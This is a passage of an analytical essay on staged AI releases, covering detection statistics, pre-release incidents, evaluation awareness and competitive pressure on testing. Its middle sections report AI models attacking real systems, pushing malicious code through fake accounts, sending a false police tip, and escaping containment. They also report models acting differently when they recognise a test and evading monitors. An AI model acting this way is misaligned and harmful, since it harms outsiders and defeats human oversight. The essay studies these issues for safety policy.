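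*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis or unusual attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last two columns of the table show how many people those percentages would represent among 800 million users and in a release stage with 10,000 users.

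| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. Many people have suicidal thoughts in any week, and some of them will tell a chatbot. To find out whether a new model makes things worse, a developer has to compare the new model's users with similar people who have the old one.

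Such a comparison needs far more people than an early stage usually has. Suppose a new model raises the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week from 0.15% to 0.18%. Among 800 million people, that would be 240,000 more users each week. By the formula for comparing two rates, a developer would need about 287,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 10,000 users in each group, the expected counts would be 15 and 18 users showing these signs, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Even if the new model doubled the rate, the developer would need nearly 16,000 users in each group.

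A limited release can miss failures if it has too few users, even if those users have many conversations. If one user writes about suicide in 50 conversations, the developer has learned about only one person. A stage can also be too short to reveal some failures, however many people it includes. If reliance on a model takes three months to develop, a four-week stage with a million new users would not reveal it.

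*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it. The effect of heavy use is therefore hard to measure, because it may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more.

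Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so someone who grew dependent on Claude over those five months would have used more than one model. Users who are fond of a chatbot are unlikely to complain about it, so a developer that waits for complaints may receive none.

Tests before release can catch part of the problem. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These tests measure whether an answer is good, which matters a great deal to a person in crisis, but they cannot measure how hundreds of acceptable answers affect someone over a year.

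A developer can't measure this in an early stage with a few thousand users, before everyone else gets the model, but a large developer could measure it after release. OpenAI could keep 287,000 randomly chosen users on an old model for six months and compare them with an equal number using the new one. The two groups together would make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. OpenAI would have to protect their privacy and stop the comparison early if one group was clearly doing worse.

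### Harm before anyone outside has access

A tiered release can only limit harm that happens after it begins. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that testing before public release starts too late. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the organisation compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must handle safely long before anyone turns them into a product. It describes three dangers:

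- Thieves could steal a model's weights as soon as the model exists, whether or not its developer ever releases it.
- Employees could secretly misuse a powerful model.
- A model with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers while staff are still using or training it.

METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and trying to forecast those abilities before training. It also wanted better security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about unreleased models. It still thought tests before public release were necessary, but not sufficient.

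When METR published this argument, it was mostly a warning about future models. In 2026, several developers reported that their models had acted on real systems without permission during tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The models treated these systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

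The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 used the connection to upload a malicious software package to a public library, and that Claude Opus 4.7 used it to attack a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the safeguards of the released versions because the tests were meant to find out what they could do without them. Such a test can therefore be more dangerous per use than a public release.

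AISI had a similar incident that summer. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

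These incidents support METR's claim that models can do harm before release, but they are milder than the third danger on METR's list. Anthropic assessed the incidents in its own tests and found that its models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given and never tried to hide what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

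Less dramatic cases occurred during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described models that had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, used web addresses to get around limits on a tool, and accessed data that should have required permission or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

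In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip through a form. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

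The small scale of this test limited the harm but did not speed up detection. The company had a record of what the model did, yet nobody recognised the problem for more than two months. Anthropic has since built a tool that, in the company's own test, blocked all the cases it had described. That is encouraging, but the tool was built to stop known cases, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop new ones. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works.

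Internal use can also work well as a first stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited number of staff use a model trained for long tasks. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access, and the public never had the faulty version. The company then used what it had learned to write new tests and improve its monitoring. OpenAI reports that, when it recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity.

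### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made a much larger interruption that August, when it slowed model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's tests had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and broken into accounts on four services. There was also early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

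For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

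The improvements did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

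In this case, detection took minutes and nearly all the delay came afterwards. Monitoring cannot limit harm if nobody has checked that the off switch works. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only after checking its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, and planned a new run with better safety training.

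Some of OpenAI's internal failures took longer to become known. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

OpenAI has since introduced something like a tiered release inside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a review before each new stage. During research, frontier models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI tests how well a model behaves before staff use it, then monitors their use closely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to write a structured,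 evidence-based argument for safety before continuing any frontier training run.

These reviews address METR's main complaint because they begin before anyone outside the company has the model. They also take into account that the first users inside an AI company often have the least restricted version of a model, whereas the first users in a normal tiered release get the most restricted one. This happens because a model in development may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains. Few people use the model at this stage, but each use may be riskier, so isolating it matters more than the number of users.

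Isolation is difficult to get right. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new training environment, the models found ways to escape from isolated virtual computers and reach the internet. It is better to find these gaps in a deliberate test than during a training run, but as with jailbreaks, the test doesn't show how many remain.

OpenAI's reviews also depend on its own judgement of what evidence is good enough to move a model forward, and outsiders see only what it publishes. METR wanted independent experts to examine such decisions. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure in Anthropic's October report but said it underlined the need for independent checks.

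### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need a model to behave the same way during a test as it will afterwards. However, a language model can sometimes detect an evaluation and may change its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless during an evaluation and then act differently in real use.

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how often it fails in real use. If it recognises 43% of the tests, 570 remain and the upper limit rises to about 0.5%. If it recognises 98.9%, 11 remain and the limit rises to 24%.

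Both percentages come from real models, but neither measures exactly what the example assumes. The 98.9% is GPT-5.2's score when OpenAI asked it to pick out ordinary tests, but a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily act on it. The 43% comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

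OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs than before that the model detected that it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with automated agents that look for misbehaviour.

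A small independent experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so it is only weak evidence of what happens on other tasks.

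In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for made a large difference, though telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. A false description of the test's purpose changed the model's success rate in the opposite direction from a true one. So a model may do badly in a test because it has wrongly inferred what its testers want.

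A model can also make the more dangerous mistake of believing that a real situation is a simulation. AISI investigated its incident with Mythos 5 by recreating the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

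Even experts looking at the same incident can disagree about why a model behaved well. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of this exercise. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test. If it came from training, it should carry over to interactions with real people, but if the models recognised the test, it might not.

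Developers can try to learn more by reading a model's reasoning or monitoring its actions, but both methods are becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the tests, without writing down any working for a monitor to read, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

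AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether somebody is monitoring them.

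A small live release has one advantage over most tests because its users make real requests. GPT-5.2 rarely mistook those for tests, and an ordinary request doesn't reveal whether 1% of users have the model or all of them do. This advantage shrinks when the first users are security specialists, who may ask the model to attack a practice network or look for flaws in old code, because such requests look much like tests. If that makes the model behave better, it could show no problems while only vetted users have access and then behave worse with the public.

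## How does competition change the length and usefulness of each stage?

A developer that holds a model back gives its rivals time to catch up. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the first main part of training) for its next models by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

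Competition may lead developers to shorten a stage of a tiered release, skip it, or overrule a warning they would otherwise have investigated. A rival may also release a similar product without restrictions, in which case the developer's own restrictions may prevent little.

### The price of another week

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates these effects. Suppose a product has a serious failure, and a stage finds it at a rate of k a week. The chance that it is still hidden after T weeks is then e^(−kT). If the developer releases the product with the failure, the expected harm is H. The developer bears a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Each week of waiting costs the developer c, including the risk that a rival overtakes it. The developer's total expected cost is

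cT + sHe^(−kT)

The first term grows with every week of waiting and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when a little more waiting would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens when c = ksHe^(−kT). The best length for the developer is therefore

T = (1/k) ln(kHs/c)

If kHs is at most c, waiting loses more than it saves from the start, so the best stage length is zero. The table uses k = 0.5 and H = 100.

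| Weekly cost of waiting (c) | Developer's share of the harm (s) | Best length for the developer | Chance of finding the failure | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.6 weeks | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 weeks | 67% | 33 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.8 weeks | 60% | 40 |
| 20 | 0.3 | no stage | 0% | 100 |

As long as there is a stage, the remaining expected harm equals c/(ks), so doubling the cost of waiting doubles that harm. The remaining harm does not depend on H, because a developer with a more dangerous product waits just long enough to bring the expected harm down to the same level.

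In the last row, a one-week stage would cost the developer 20 and prevent about 39 in expected harm. But the developer would bear only about 12 of that harm, so it skips the stage. The stage's net benefit to society would be more than the difference of about 19, because part of the developer's cost is business that would go to a rival rather than disappear.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose a tester gives a warning that has probability q of being right, and investigating it and fixing any problem would take two weeks. Waiting is worthwhile if qsH is greater than 2c. With c at 5 and s at 1, the developer should investigate any warning that is more than 10% likely to be right. With c at 20, the threshold rises to 40%. If s also falls to 0.3, the developer would do better to release the product without waiting, even if the warning were certain to be right.

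A rival's release instead reduces the harm that a restriction can prevent. If attackers can already use an equivalent model, and 60% of the harm would happen anyway, H falls from 100 to 40. With c at 20 and s at 1, the stage then disappears. This happened in part with GPT-2, when two graduates released a model as large as the version OpenAI was still withholding. It happened again in November 2026, when an open-weight model caught up with Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

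A rival's release does not protect a developer's users from faults in the developer's own model, such as deleting their files. A developer that drops a stage because a rival has released first may be right that the stage would do little to prevent misuse, but may still miss these faults.

In the model, a stage is equally likely to find the failure in any week, which is often untrue. If a harm takes three months to develop, a stage of 4.6 weeks would miss it just as one of 1.8 weeks would, so competition doesn't reduce detection. At the other extreme, canary deployments reveal most catastrophic software failures within an hour, which is too short for a rival to gain much. Competition reduces detection most when failures take weeks to find.

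### A race with one winner

The loss from being overtaken is fixed in this model, but in reality it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals' choices directly. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

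A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety p, the second team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)p. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below p − Δ, which is then also the value of winning. It will hold back only if (1 − e)p is at least p − Δ. The highest safety the leader can choose without losing is therefore

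p = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is larger than that. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 chooses a safety of 0.2, and so causes a disaster four times in five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.4. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

Adding teams increases the danger because it reduces the typical lead. When μ and e both equal 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

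More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information also increases the risk. In the same example, if neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of one half, and a disaster happens half the time. If they know the capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a team that knows how close the race is can see how much caution would make it lose.

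The model leaves out several things that would make a real race safer. It has one prize and one winner, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that loses one round can win the next. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. If so, some safety work would raise a team's score instead of lowering it. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator.

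In another respect, the model is too optimistic. In it, a team that causes a disaster loses everything, so each team takes that loss into account. Real developers usually bear only part of the harm their products do, so they have less reason to be cautious than the teams in the model.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline also discourages waiting. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and in return the agency aims to decide by set deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports a 2008 target of ten months for 90% of new drugs and six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

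Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard tested whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare the timing of approvals before and after the law. The trade magazine MM+M reports that since 1993, the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and 14% of them later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

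The FDA disputed the study's data and conclusion and was preparing a rebuttal soon after publication, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* A few errors in the data could change the result because those percentages represent only about 14 and six drugs. If the FDA had actually approved five of the 14 outside the two-month window, the rates would be about 10% and 5%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. However, Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a different set of drugs, which makes it less likely that a few wrong dates explain the result.

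It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs that worry them, and those drugs would be riskier whenever the FDA approved them. Comparing approvals before and after the law can show that deadlines changed when the FDA decides, but it can't show that the drugs approved just before the deadline were otherwise similar to the rest. FDA reviewers also have no competitors, so the study is evidence about time pressure in general rather than competition.

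### Races between biologists

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied time pressure caused by competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so scientists must weigh the benefit of doing better work against the risk that somebody else will publish before them. Their model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and that scientists therefore rush the most important work.

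This field is unusually easy to study because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of each structure's quality. As predicted, scientists finished structures with more potential faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly to blame, though important proteins may also be harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures deposited since the archive began in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

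Losing such a race harms a team less than one might expect. Hill and Stein (2023) found in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it. They were also nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, according to iSchools, an association of information schools. When Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, the scientists greatly overestimated both their chance of losing a race and the harm it would do them.

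If AI developers make the same mistake, they will shorten their stages more than is in their own interest. Suppose the true cost of waiting is 5 a week, as in the first row of the table, but the developer believes it is 20. It ends the stage after 1.8 weeks instead of 4.6, which raises its expected total cost, including its share of the harm, from about 33 to about 49.

Structural biology is a useful comparison, but the stakes are lower because another team can redo a poor structure and few people are likely to get hurt in the meantime. A scientist's name also stays attached to the work for years, while a company may expect users to forget a faulty model once the next one comes out.

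### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this reckless. The report linked the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

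OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. A spokesperson later referred questions to the company's newly updated safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The Decoder reports that these rules provide for automated tests that can keep pace with frequent updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

The reply could be right in principle, because a shorter stage can be more likely to find a failure if detection is faster. In the stage-length model with c at 20 and s at 1, doubling the detection rate k from 0.5 to 1 shortens the best stage from 1.8 to 1.6 weeks but raises the chance of finding the failure from 60% to 80%.

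But the cut that the newspaper described was much larger. OpenAI's methods would have to work 26 times as fast to find as much in one week as testers used to find in 26. Computers can easily repeat known tests that quickly. Such a speedup is less plausible for dangers that nobody has thought of, which testers often find by using a model for a long time and following up whatever seems odd. Figures for how many problems OpenAI's testers found in each week of a long evaluation would largely settle the question, but OpenAI did not publish them.

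Two weeks after the report, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, but OpenAI's decision to launch despite the testers' doubts fits the model.

According to The Decoder, under the 2025 rules an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management decides. The managers who weigh a warning therefore also answer for revenue and for the company's position against its rivals. Outsiders know little about how much influence the safety staff have. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

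### What developers have promised to do if a rival goes first

OpenAI wrote the effect of a rival's release into its rules in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets itself four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
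- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The third condition matters most and is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. If a careless rival has already made a dangerous ability available to everyone, one more source adds little risk. Several developers could each truthfully make this argument and lower their safeguards to just above the weakest developer's. The requirement to announce the change is a useful check because it at least lets others dispute the reasoning.

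In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, it still judged its Astra model by the existing framework and rated it Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In theory, a rival's release could now affect the safeguards on much more dangerous models than those that existed when OpenAI wrote the clause.

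Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from its original 2023 policy. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

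Anthropic argues in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

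Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that could soon match the model is well protected, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so. If only one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

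"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. These promises may therefore already matter.

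Neither promise to delay applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are a few months apart and none can be sure how careful the others are. In the race model, the leader also has the least room to be careful in this situation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it keeps the right to pause in such cases, but it has not promised to do so.

Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that some safeguards do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own use of them may depend on what others do. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators.

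All three companies therefore treat a rival's behaviour as a possible reason to do less. That is partly reasonable, since a restriction that prevents no harm is a waste. But each company decides for itself whether the conditions have been met, and gains commercially if it decides they have.

### Holding back despite competition

Companies in a close race have also made large sacrifices of time and performance when no rule required it. Anthropic postponed its next models even though no security incident had forced it to, and Constantin reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse improve. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

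Part of the explanation may be that caution is sometimes good for business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices attract talented staff and other companies copy them to avoid losing recruits. He writes that customers sometimes have the same effect. He also concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that a company in the lead has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mainly his own experience of recruiting, which outsiders cannot check.

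Restricted access can also make a product more attractive, as the rush to join Bing Chat's waitlist suggests. If a restriction brings in customers, the developer loses less each week it waits and may even gain. It then has no commercial reason to hurry, but has a reason to exaggerate the danger or keep the restriction after it stops being useful.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for its delay, either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A single day's price is weak evidence, though, and investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours, which some experts dismissed, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

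Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. With open weights, a developer has to take such precautions before release.

The lower score was a small sacrifice for Moonshot. The model still scored far higher than its predecessor's 33%. Most customers also have no use for a model that is good at attacking computers, so Moonshot probably lost few of them. The case shows that a competitor will accept a lower score for safety when it gives up little by doing so. It is much less certain that it would accept a delay of several months.

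### Waiting together

If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind by waiting. In the stage-length model, a shared rule would lower c without changing H, so stages would get longer even if developers didn't care more about safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that companies may have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt.

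Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI made a similar argument around the start of December 2026, when it proposed shared rules and described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each in a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal did not specify where the first threshold should lie or how a developer would pass the check.

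OpenAI also published figures on how well its models predicted text over time, as a possible common measure of progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, so such figures are most useful as part of an agreement that limits what companies do with them. Information about rivals' safeguards should make a race less dangerous, because a developer has less to lose by waiting if it can verify that its rivals are waiting too. Anthropic's promise to match well-protected competitors depends on this kind of evidence.

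Amodei's proposals give an idea of how much competition shortens a stage. Nolan reports that he suggests the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new practice, and Amodei has said that the period may grow.

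## When is another stage worth the delay?

Even if a law made every developer wait, someone would have to decide how long. Waiting postpones a product's benefits as well as its harms, so another stage is worthwhile only if what people learn or do in that time prevents more harm than the delay causes. Economists have modelled this choice for AI, and their answers range from releasing at once to waiting for decades. They disagree mainly about how people find out that a technology is harmful and whether people can stop using it afterwards.

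### Testing on a small group first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a release in two periods. In the first, a developer beta tests an AI system with a limited number of people. In the second, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. More testers mean more harm if the system is harmful, but also a better chance of finding that out.

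If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm from the start, the best choice is to skip the test and release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the best number of testers is

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

or κ, if the formula gives more than that. N is the whole population, and κ is the number of testers who would be certain to reveal how harmful the system is. α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the first few testers teach the developer most. Λ compares the expected long-run gain per person from knowing the result with the expected loss from exposing one more person now.

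Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 10 million and α is 0.5. If Λ is 0.1, the best test exposes 2.5 million people and has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that ignores part of the harm to others will overestimate Λ. If it puts Λ at 0.2, it will test on 10 million people. So in this model, commercial developers expose too many people in their tests.

A tax equal to the harm would keep developers from releasing too widely if they and regulators agreed about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than regulators and that regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs. An optimistic developer expects a small tax bill, so it still releases too widely. In their model, the best policy is for a regulator to cap the number of testers, then approve or withdraw the system after seeing the results, which works whatever the developer believes.

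Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a test. The example fits only loosely, because Anthropic chose partners who could repair software, not people who would behave like the public. The paper's model cannot capture this difference because, in it, all testers are alike.

### Waiting for decades

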